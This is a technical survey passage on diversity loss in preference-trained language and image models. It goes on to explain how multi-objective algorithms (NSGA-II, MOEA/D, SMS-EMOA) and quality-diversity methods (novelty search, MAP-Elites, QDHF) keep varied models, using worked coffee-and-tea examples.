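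Other work attributes more of the narrowing to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, models gave answers with only one meaning to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Many of those questions have one correct answer, so this is limited evidence of harm. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* compared training stages in a controlled set-up and found that fine-tuning and reward-based training differently affect the variety of next-word predictions and of whole outputs. The stage that reduces diversity most appears to depend on the model, its data and the measure.

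Researchers can sometimes trace a model's habit to its source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Do labellers prefer familiar answers?

Preference data can also favour conventional answers because labellers do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that labellers tend to choose the answer that a base model gives a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. A reward model that perfectly predicts people's choices will reproduce this tendency, known as typicality bias.

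The bias would add to the narrowing that the KL-penalised objective already causes. Suppose labellers' choices add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to the reward of each answer. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_0(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r_0$ is the reward without the bonus. Two answers with the same $r_0$ no longer keep their original ratio. If the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, and $\alpha = \beta$, the ratio rises from 4 to 16 and coffee's share rises to 94%.

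Whether this is a bias depends on why labellers choose familiar text. The more predictable of two equally correct answers may be easier to read. Typicality bias also can't explain Think's large loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which used no preference pairs.

### How similar are the answers of current models?

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar finished models' answers were to 100 open-ended queries based on real conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each query from every model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

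For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answer different questions, so they would differ however creative the models were. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

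Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The comparison matters because people have likened time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often does the same may be reflecting human habits accurately. Jiang and colleagues also tested models only after training, so their results show how similar current models are, but not how much preference training contributed.

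### Do the answers match the spread of human opinion?

Simulating an opinion survey calls for a distributionally pluralistic model, and a model can fall short by producing too much variety as well as too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's outputs with a target distribution and finds that they can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

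On simple choices, though, concentration can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, one option was over a million times as likely as another (a natural log ratio above 14). Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve the log ratio, but the favoured option would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

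Reward models may also handle divided opinion poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and other automatic judges. The correlation was lower for answers on which people disagreed and for answers of similar quality. Part of the drop for answers of similar quality is expected, because their average ratings leave less variation for any score to predict.

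### Preference mode collapse in image models

Developers also train image generators on human preferences. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "preference mode collapse" for a form of reward hacking in which a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images. The similar term "preference collapse" concerns the share of minority preferences rather than the variety of images.

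The DivGenBench benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for people's identities, artistic style, layout, and tonal qualities such as brightness. The prompts explicitly request different attributes, such as a black-and-white image. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can still produce different things when asked, which is closer to steerability than to variety among images generated from the same prompt.

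Chen and colleagues tested the image model FLUX.1-dev before and after training with three existing methods. Each method used HPS-v2.1, a reward model based on human preferences, alone or with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. Higher is better for every score except identity, where lower is better.

| Model | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
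| DanceGRPO, HPS only | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS only | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO, HPS only | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

With HPS alone, Flow-GRPO raised the HPS reward from 0.310 to 0.367 but lost three quarters of the original model's style score. SRPO improved on the original model in three of the four categories, but its HPS reward fell to 0.296. Training preserved variety best where it did not increase the reward. Adding CLIP restored much of what Flow-GRPO had lost, which suggests that the model trained on HPS alone had partly stopped following its prompts.

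### When does narrowing remove only bad answers?

A model that stops making mistakes often gives less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from other losses of diversity by comparing the drop in diversity among all answers with the drop among correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and, on two sets of programming tasks, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Nearly all of the measured narrowing on HumanEval therefore came from removing wrong programs.

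Losing correct alternatives can still limit accuracy when developers sample several answers to a mathematics problem and choose the most common one, because this voting helps only if the answers differ. On a set of algebra problems, a version of RL-Zero and Think, with Think's written reasoning switched off, each solved about 49%. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

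A language-model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This training benefits a reader who wants one story, while someone who asks for 16 gets better stories that are more alike.

### Can prompting or sampling restore variety?

Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling images. This wording raised the effective number of dimensions that a single model's embeddings covered from 17.4 to 28.9. Across the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically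 significant, and up to 45% of answers were too unclear to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues note that asking for novelty helped only marginally in an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench.

Changing the sampling method has had less success. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which sets the cut-off for unlikely words according to the model's confidence, at a temperature of 2, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human evaluations had never shown min-p to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but their main test was switching off Think's written reasoning, a much narrower change than rewriting the prompt.

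Verbalized sampling has the model list alternative answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. This can work because a model may describe a distribution that it fails to reproduce when sampled repeatedly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* points out that the method is less useful when each answer has to come from a separate call.

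## How does NSGA-II keep many trade-offs at once?

Multi-objective selection keeps several models, each with a different balance between the objectives, whereas rewriting a prompt or changing the sampling method draws more variety out of one model. In this section, a mode is one such balance. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced the most widely used algorithm of this kind, NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II). It ranks candidates by Pareto dominance, then breaks ties in favour of candidates whose scores are far from those of other candidates.

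### One generation

NSGA-II works with a population of fixed size $N$, which usually starts out random. Each generation has five steps:

1. Choose parents by binary tournament. The algorithm draws two members of the population at random, and the better one becomes a parent.
2. Apply crossover and mutation to the parents until there are $N$ offspring.
3. Merge the $N$ parents and $N$ offspring into a pool of $2N$ candidates.
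4. Sort the pool into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. With those set aside, the candidates that nothing remaining dominates form the second front, and so on.
5. Fill the $N$ places in the next population front by front. If a front has more members than there are places left, keep the members with the largest crowding distance.

NSGA-II merges parents with offspring before selection, so a good model can survive even if its offspring are worse. Evolutionary researchers call this elitism, and the first version of NSGA lacked it.

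To sort the pool, the algorithm counts how many others dominate each candidate and lists the ones that candidate dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. For each of them, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of every candidate on its list, and those that reach zero form the second front. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the population size, whereas in the first version of NSGA it could grow with the cube.

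The crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a solution on its own front. For solution $i$ and objective $m$, let $f_m^{+}(i)$ and $f_m^{-}(i)$ be the scores of its nearest neighbours above and below on that objective. With $M$ objectives, the distance is

$$d(i) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{f_m^{+}(i) - f_m^{-}(i)}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}}$$

where $f_m^{\max}$ and $f_m^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores on the front. The solutions with those scores have a neighbour on only one side, so the algorithm gives them an infinite distance. Dividing by the range puts the objectives on a common scale. Without it, a harmlessness score out of 100 would swamp a helpfulness score between 0 and 1.

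The binary tournament uses the same two criteria. The candidate from the better front wins, and if both come from the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins.

### Five models and three places

Suppose five hypothetical models compete for three places. (A full pool would have six candidates, but a sixth that was worse than the others on both scores would change nothing.)

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Front | Crowding distance |
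|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.37 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 | not needed |

C dominates E because it is better on both scores. Nothing dominates A, B, C or D, so the first front has four members, one more than there are places. A is the most helpful and D the most harmless, so both have an infinite distance. On the first front, helpfulness ranges over 0.18 and harmlessness over 0.23. B's neighbours are A and C, and C's are B and D, which gives

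$$d(B) = \frac{0.90-0.80}{0.18} + \frac{0.85-0.72}{0.23} \approx 1.12, \qquad d(C) = \frac{0.85-0.72}{0.18} + \frac{0.95-0.80}{0.23} \approx 1.37$$

The three places go to A, D and C. B loses its place because its neighbours are closer, even though no other model is better on both scores.

An equal-weight sum scores D at 0.835, B and C at 0.825 each, A at 0.81 and E at 0.80. A developer who wanted one model would get D. If the developer kept three models by the same sum, they would be D, B and C, and the most helpful model would be discarded.

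### How well does the selection rule work?

Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two earlier algorithms on nine two-objective mathematical test problems, using 25,000 evaluations per run. NSGA-II spread its solutions most evenly on all nine problems and came closest to the true Pareto front on seven. These functions take almost no compute to evaluate, whereas scoring a language model once means generating and judging many answers. A search over adapters may therefore be limited to far fewer evaluations.

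One of the test problems, ZDT4, has a huge number of local fronts, which are sets of solutions that small changes cannot improve. NSGA-II got stuck on one of them but still spread its solutions well along it. It reached the true front after Deb and colleagues changed the settings so that mutation spread offspring more widely. An even spread of models therefore does not show that the models are good.

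The infinite distances also protect extreme solutions, even ones that nobody wants. A model that scored 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.05 on harmlessness would join the first front in the example, because no other model is as helpful. Deb and colleagues' constraint-handling method can prevent this. It ranks every candidate that meets the constraints above every candidate that breaks them, and ranks those that break them by how badly they do so. If the developer required a harmlessness score of at least 0.75, A would fall below even E, and B, C and D would take the three places.

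When NSGA-II cuts the last front, it computes the crowding distances once and does not update them as it removes solutions, a weakness that Zheng and Doerr (2022) point out in *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*. Suppose six models lie along a straight front at positions 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.8 and 1, and two have to go. The two in the middle have the smallest crowding distance, so the algorithm removes both and leaves a gap of 0.6. If it removed one of them and recalculated, the other would no longer have the smallest distance, so it would stay and the largest gap would be 0.45. Zheng and Doerr credit Kukkonen and Deb with proposing this correction in 2006, and show that it can be about as fast as the original rule.

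Crowding distance is also less reliable with three or more objectives, because a solution's nearest neighbour on one objective may be far away on the others. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) traces the algorithm's proven difficulties with many objectives to this weakness.

### Why a weighted sum can miss part of the front

Without NSGA-II, a developer could try to find many trade-offs by repeatedly optimising a weighted sum of the objectives with different weights. If all the weights are positive, each winner is on the Pareto front. But some points on the front don't win under any positive weights, as the earlier example with four models showed.

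A more extreme example has three models with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but the third never has the highest weighted sum. Its sum is always 0.4, while the other two have sums of $w$ and $1-w$, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, and at least one of those is always 0.5 or more.

On a chart of the two scores, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum slides this line outwards until it touches the last available point. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it can never touch a point that lies in a dent between two others. In *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, Emmerich and Deutz (2018) note that where the front curves inwards, weighted sums tend to find only its extremes.

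A weighted sum can miss a model that sits in even a shallow dent. In the five-model example, D has the highest weighted sum if the weight on helpfulness is below about 0.54, B has the highest between 0.54 and 0.62, and A has the highest above that. C never has the highest, although it lies only slightly inside the line from B to D. NSGA-II keeps C and discards B, even though a weighted sum could have found B.

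It is less clear that users lose anything when C is missing. If a developer randomly sent 62% of prompts to B and the rest to D, the average scores would be about 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.86 for harmlessness, slightly better than C's. In the three-model example, alternating between the two extreme models gives an average of 0.5 on both objectives, compared with the third model's 0.4. But each answer would still come from one extreme, so someone who needs a single answer that is both somewhat helpful and somewhat harmless would be better off with the third model.

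### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Another way to combine objectives can find the points in a dent. Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from an ideal point $z^*$, which consists of the best score on each objective taken separately. It then judges a model by its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

$$g(x \mid \lambda) = \max_i \; \lambda_i\,\big(z_i^* - f_i(x)\big)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is model $x$'s score on objective $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that objective, and the model with the lowest $g$ wins. In the three-model example, the ideal point is (1, 1). With both weights at 0.5, the extreme models each have $g = 0.5$, because each falls short of the ideal by 1 on one objective. The third model falls short by 0.6 on both, so it has $g = 0.3$ and wins. It still wins when the weight on helpfulness is anywhere between 0.375 and 0.625.

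In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. The Tchebycheff value depends only on the worst weighted shortfall, so a surplus elsewhere does not help. With equal weights, the Tchebycheff value selects C from the five models, whereas the weighted sum selects D. *MOEA/D* (Zhang and Li, 2007) states that every point on the Pareto front is optimal for some Tchebycheff weights.

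Looking only at the worst shortfall can also produce ties between a model and one that dominates it. Suppose a new model scored 0.85 on both objectives. It would dominate C, which has the same harmlessness score but is less helpful. With equal weights, though, the two would tie, because each model's largest shortfall is the 0.10 gap between its harmlessness score and the ideal of 0.95. Emmerich and Deutz describe a common way to break such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the objectives.

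The formula has a kink wherever a different objective becomes the worst. Zhang and Li note that this doesn't matter for an evolutionary algorithm that doesn't use derivatives. The Tchebycheff value is also a single number, so a single score doesn't have to miss the dent as the weighted sum does. Gradient descent can also produce more than one trade-off, since methods such as rewarded soups blend the weights of models trained on different rewards.

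### MOEA/D

Zhang and Li's MOEA/D (multiobjective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition) uses scalarisation to maintain a population. The developer chooses a set of weight vectors, such as 100 ranging from all the weight on helpfulness to all of it on harmlessness. Each vector defines a subproblem, usually with the Tchebycheff formula, and the population contains the best solution found so far for each subproblem.

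Subproblems with similar weights should have similar solutions, so each subproblem has a neighbourhood made up of the subproblems with the closest weights. The algorithm visits each subproblem in turn and combines two randomly chosen solutions from its neighbourhood into a new one. If the new solution beats the best score so far on any objective, the algorithm updates the ideal point. It then goes through the subproblems in the neighbourhood and replaces the current solution wherever the new one does at least as well, so one new solution can replace several old ones. A separate archive stores the non-dominated solutions found during the run.

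If the neighbourhood is too small, the parents are nearly identical and their offspring explore little, but if it is too large, the parents and their offspring may be poorly suited to the subproblem.

MOEA/D gets its variety from the weights, so it doesn't need a crowding distance, but the choice of weights strongly affects which models it keeps. Suppose three subproblems put weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on helpfulness, and the five models compete for each. The winners are A, C and D, the same three that NSGA-II keeps. With weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the winners are B, C and D, and A, the most helpful model, is lost. Zhang and Li also caution that evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced solutions. In their experiments, the Tchebycheff version performed about as well as NSGA-II on continuous test problems. A version with a different scalarisation did much better on problems with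 three objectives.

### Hypervolume and SMS-EMOA

A whole set of models can also be scored at once, using a measure called hypervolume. With two objectives, each model is a point on a chart, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. A reference point sits towards the bottom left, where both scores are worse than any model's. Each model forms a rectangle with the reference point at its bottom-left corner and the model at its top-right corner. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

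The shaded area grows when a model improves on both scores or when a new model fills a gap in the front. With a reference point at (0.5, 0.5), the five models cover an area of 0.153. E adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside C's. Removing only D would shrink the area by 0.022, removing only A would shrink it by 0.011, and removing only B or only C would shrink it by 0.004.

*SMS-EMOA* (Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich, 2007) introduced an algorithm built around this measure. SMS stands for S-metric selection (the S-metric is another name for the hypervolume), and EMOA for evolutionary multi-objective algorithm. At each step, the algorithm creates one offspring, adds it to the population, sorts the population into fronts as NSGA-II does, and removes the member of the worst front that contributes the least area. Among the five models, it would remove E first, and B and C would tie for the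 next removal. Emmerich and Deutz point out that the population's hypervolume can never fall from one step to the next as long as the reference point stays fixed.

The position of the reference point can change the result. If it moves to (0.7, 0.7), A's contribution shrinks to 0.001, because A's harmlessness score of 0.72 is barely above the new limit. After removing E, the algorithm would remove A, even though NSGA-II guarantees A a place. Selecting by hypervolume also does not space solutions perfectly evenly. Emmerich and Deutz report that with two objectives, the solutions end up closest together where a gain on one objective means an equal loss on the other.

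### Different scores and different behaviour

All three algorithms select on scores alone, but models with the same scores can behave differently. Researchers often study these algorithms on a test problem called OneMinMax, which appears in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2021). Each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. One objective counts the zeros and the other counts the ones, so no string dominates any other. The strings 0011 and 1100 differ in every position, yet both score (2, 2). For strings of length four, a population of 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111 covers the entire front but leaves out 11 of the 16 possible strings.

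The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose that model B always suggests coffee, and a new model that always suggests tea has the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The new model becomes B's nearest neighbour on both objectives. B's crowding distance falls from 1.12 to between 0.50 and 0.63, depending on how the algorithm orders tied scores, and the tea model's distance is in the same range. If there were only four places, A, C and D would take three, and either the coffee model or the tea model would be dropped. Yet two models that both suggest coffee could be far apart on the front because one adds a long warning about caffeine.

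Deb and colleagues mention that the crowding distance can use the solutions' parameters instead of their scores. For adapters, that would mean comparing weights, but different weights can produce the same answers.

It is more direct to compare outputs, as Galván, Trujillo and Stapleton (2021) did in *Semantics in Multi-objective Genetic Programming*. They evolved small programs that sort examples into two classes, one much rarer than the other, and defined a program's behaviour as the list of its outputs on a dataset. They measured how far each program's outputs were from those of a program in the sparsest part of the first front, and used that distance as an additional objective. This produced more non-dominated solutions and a larger average hypervolume than standard NSGA-II. These programs are easy to compare because they all produce outputs for the same list of examples, but there is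 no equally obvious way to measure the distance between two written answers to the same question.

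## What does quality-diversity search add, and who decides which behaviours are different?

NSGA-II can discard a model that always suggests tea if its scores match those of a model that always suggests coffee. Quality-diversity search avoids this by making candidates compete mainly with others that behave similarly. It measures a candidate's fitness, which is its score on the task, separately from its behaviour descriptor, which is one or more numbers that describe what it does. This section calls each kind of behaviour a mode, and the descriptor determines where one mode ends and the next begins.

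### Novelty search

Quality-diversity search developed from novelty search, which does not select for quality. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that an objective can lead a search away from its goal. A robot in a maze that earns points for getting close to the exit may get stuck in a dead end right beside it, because every route out begins by moving away from the exit. Novelty search rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones, so a robot that turns back and explores another corridor scores well.

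The usual novelty score, according to the survey by Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours in behaviour space:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert b(x) - b(x_i)\rVert$$

Here $b(x)$ is the descriptor of candidate $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the candidates with the closest descriptors. Suppose the descriptor is the percentage of a model's drink suggestions that contain caffeine, and the existing models have values of 40, 90, 95 and 100. With $k = 2$, a new model at 92 is 2 and 3 away from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 2.5. A new model at 10 is 30 and 80 away, so its novelty is 55.

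The target changes during the search, and Gomes (2013) describes novelty search as unaffected by premature convergence because it has no fixed objective. But novelty search also has no standard of quality. A model that answered in gibberish would never suggest caffeine, so its novelty would be 65, the highest possible in this example. A model that switched from coffee to black tea would gain no novelty, because the percentage would stay the same.

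### Novelty as an extra objective

Researchers can bring quality back by giving a multi-objective algorithm such as NSGA-II two objectives, fitness and novelty. Mouret and Doncieux (2009) did something similar for robots whose early controllers all get the lowest possible score, so that selection can't favour any of them. They added an objective based on the distance between behaviours, to keep the population exploring until some controller scored above the minimum. They tested this on a mobile robot that had to seek out light, and the results were qualitatively similar to those of a method that guided evolution through several subgoals.

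*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* explains that comparing behaviours rather than genomes avoids the need to compute distances between structures. Comparing adapters by their behaviour has the same advantage.

If novelty is a separate objective, even the gibberish model would be on the Pareto front, because no other model is as novel. In *Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved virtual creatures that had to move around, a task on which populations tend to converge on whichever body shape is easiest to exploit. One objective rewarded unusual bodies. The other handled quality differently, by rewarding a creature for outperforming the creatures with the most similar bodies.

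Local competition, which compares each model only with its nearest neighbours, would help a tea model with a helpfulness of 0.70 in a population where the coffee models score 0.90. The tea model would lose against the whole population, but its nearest neighbours might be other tea models at 0.60 and 0.65, and it would beat both. Lehman and Stanley found that local competition produced more varieties of working creature in a single run than competition against the whole population.

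### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, makes competition local in a simpler way. It divides behaviour space into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell. (The name stands for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites".) The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create some random candidates and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random.
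3. Make an altered copy of it by mutation, or combine it with another by crossover.
4. Measure the new candidate's fitness and behaviour.
5. Find the matching cell. If it is empty, store the new candidate there. If it is occupied, keep whichever candidate has the higher fitness.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out. Suppose the candidates are models for the office, fitness is helpfulness, and the grid has six cells, one for each combination of three drinks (coffee, tea and water) and two reply lengths. Five models arrive in this order:

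| Model | Usual drink | Usual length | Helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee | short | 0.80 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | coffee | long | 0.70 | fills an empty cell |
| 3 | coffee | short | 0.90 | replaces model 1 |
| 4 | tea | long | 0.60 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | coffee | long | 0.65 | discarded |

Model 5 is more helpful than model 4, but the archive discards it because model 2 already does the same thing better.

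Coverage is the share of cells that contain a candidate, here three out of six, or 50%. The QD score adds up the fitness of the stored candidates:

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{\text{cells } c}\; \max_{x \,:\, b(x) \in c} f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the fitness of $x$ and an empty cell counts as zero. The example scores 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.2. An archive with a model in every cell, each with a helpfulness of only 0.40, would score 2.4, although every user who wanted coffee or a long reply about tea would be worse off.

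Coverage in this sense is also a looser measure than mode coverage, which counts only the modes that a set of models serves adequately. If adequate means a helpfulness of at least 0.65, the models in the example cover two of the six modes, or 33%.

MAP-Elites could instead run a separate search for each cell, but according to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the field's central hypothesis is that searching for all the solutions together is faster. In their example, a six-legged robot learns to walk in every direction. A search for forward gaits would discard a gait that makes the robot turn right. MAP-Elites stores it as a way to turn right, and a small change to it may later produce a good forward gait.

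Each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Five descriptors with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells, so filling them all would take at least 100,000 evaluations, four times as many as Deb and colleagues used in each run of NSGA-II. One remedy is to divide the descriptor space into a fixed number of regions, each containing the points closest to its centre, but each region then covers a wider range of behaviour than a grid cell would.

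### A grid over scores and a grid over behaviour

An archive can also use scores as its descriptors, as EvoPref does with its grid over helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. If a coffee model and a tea model have the same scores, this kind of grid keeps only one of them because they share a cell, while a grid over drinks keeps both. A grid over scores may also keep two coffee models if their scores differ, while a grid over drinks keeps only the better one.

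The choice of grid should therefore depend on what users disagree about. A grid over scores suits an office where people want different degrees of caution. If they want different drinks, filling most of that grid is not evidence that the archive meets their needs.

A grid over scores also has cells for bad models. If the grid divides helpfulness and harmlessness into three levels each, filling every cell requires a model that is both unhelpful and harmful. NSGA-II would normally remove such a model because other models dominate it.

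### One objective for each behaviour

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, connect the two families of methods by turning each desired behaviour into an objective. They spread a large number of target behaviours, such as 10,000, across behaviour space. The value of candidate $x$ for target $b_m$ is

$$v_m(x) = f(x)\, e^{-\lVert b_m - b(x)\rVert^2/\gamma^2}$$

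A candidate has a high value for a target if it is good and behaves much like the target. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the value falls as the candidate's behaviour gets further from the target. Keeping one candidate for each of 10,000 targets would be impractical, so Lin and colleagues look for a much smaller set and record, for each target, the value of the best candidate in the set. One of their methods adds up these values.

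Suppose the descriptor is the share of answers that suggest tea, the two targets are 0 (always coffee) and 1 (always tea), and $\gamma = 1$. A coffee model has a fitness of 0.9, a tea model has 0.7, and a mixed model that suggests each drink half the time has 0.8.

| Set of models | Value for coffee | Value for tea | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| Mixed | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
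| Coffee and mixed | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| Coffee and tea | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 |

A developer who can keep only one model should choose the mixed one, but the best pair excludes it and consists of the coffee and tea models. Lin and colleagues also prove that returns diminish, meaning that adding a model to a set never raises the sum by more than adding it to one of that set's subsets would.

Another of their methods minimises the shortfall on the worst-served target, which extends Tchebycheff scalarisation from single solutions to sets. In a test that arranged coloured circles to reproduce a target image, all of this method's solutions ended up in one of the evaluation grid's roughly 1,000 cells. A smoothed version of the same formula reached about 63 cells. The two versions have nearly the same optimum, so the difference came from the optimisation, which can fail to achieve coverage even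 when the objective rewards it.

The smoothed version had the highest QD score on that test, 5,678 compared with 5,086 for SQUAD, an earlier method that pushes similar solutions apart. SQUAD did better, 457 to 320, on a measure that weights the variety of the solutions by their quality, and it had nearly twice the QD score on a test with generated faces. Lin and colleagues claim only that their approach is competitive. Their approach requires derivatives of both the fitness and the descriptor, which developers don't have when people or yes-or-no classifiers judge written answers.

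### Descriptors chosen by hand

All these methods cover only the differences that someone decided to measure. For example, the office archive could fill all six cells even if none of its models ever suggests an iced drink.

Roboticists ran into this problem early. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* notes that researchers had been designing a new similarity measure for each problem, and looks for general measures based only on a robot's sensor and motor readings. A 2026 project, *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, still calls choosing the success condition, fitness and descriptor the main difficulty. It says this choice normally takes an expert, and instead samples many possible measures.

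Recent work with language models has mostly relied on descriptors that are easy to compute. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to write code that defines what a learning agent observes and is rewarded for. Its grid sorts these designs by the number of values observed and the length of the reward code. A run evaluates only 30 designs and usually fills 15 to 20 cells. But two reward functions of different lengths can encourage the same behaviour, so a filled grid doesn't show that the agents act differently.

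The descriptors in *DEI* (2026) are closer to behaviour. Its candidates are small programs that fight for control of a shared memory. One descriptor is the share of the memory a program touches, and the other is the program's length multiplied by how long it survives. *DEI* assesses quality separately, against a held-out set of human-written programs.

*Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) builds an archive of written planning rules for agents that perceive and act in an environment. The archive is built in advance so that an agent can switch to another policy when it has difficulty. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to the problems on which a language model trains, sorting them into categories and evolving harder but still solvable ones. This comes closest to training a model, but the archive contains problems with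 checkable answers, so the model doesn't learn what people prefer from it.

### Learning descriptors from judgements

People often find it easier to say which of two things is more like a third than to list the ways things can differ. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (QDHF; Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Diversity from Human Feedback* (DivHF; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) use such judgements to learn a descriptor. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; 2023) instead lets people name the differences in plain language and has a language model judge them.

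| Method | What it searched over | Who judged the differences |
|---|---|---|
| QDHF | settings of a robot arm, controllers for a maze robot, inputs to an image generator | a program for the robots, an image-similarity model for the images |
| DivHF | controllers for four simulated walking robots | a program |
| QDAIF | opinion pieces, stories and poems | a language model |

None of the three trained an assistant on preferences. The searches over images and texts did not change the generating models' weights. Despite the names of the first two methods, no person judged similarity during their searches, although the image-similarity model had learned from human judgements.

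QDHF shows a judge three solutions and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. It represents each solution as a point $z$ in a space with few dimensions, usually two, and adjusts the space to reduce the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where the judge has said that solution 1 is more like solution 2, and $D$ is the distance between two points. The loss reaches zero when solution 3 is at least $m$ further from solution 1 than solution 2 is. MAP-Elites then divides this space into cells. Early solutions tend to be poor, so Ding and colleagues ask for new judgements and adjust the space at four points during the run.

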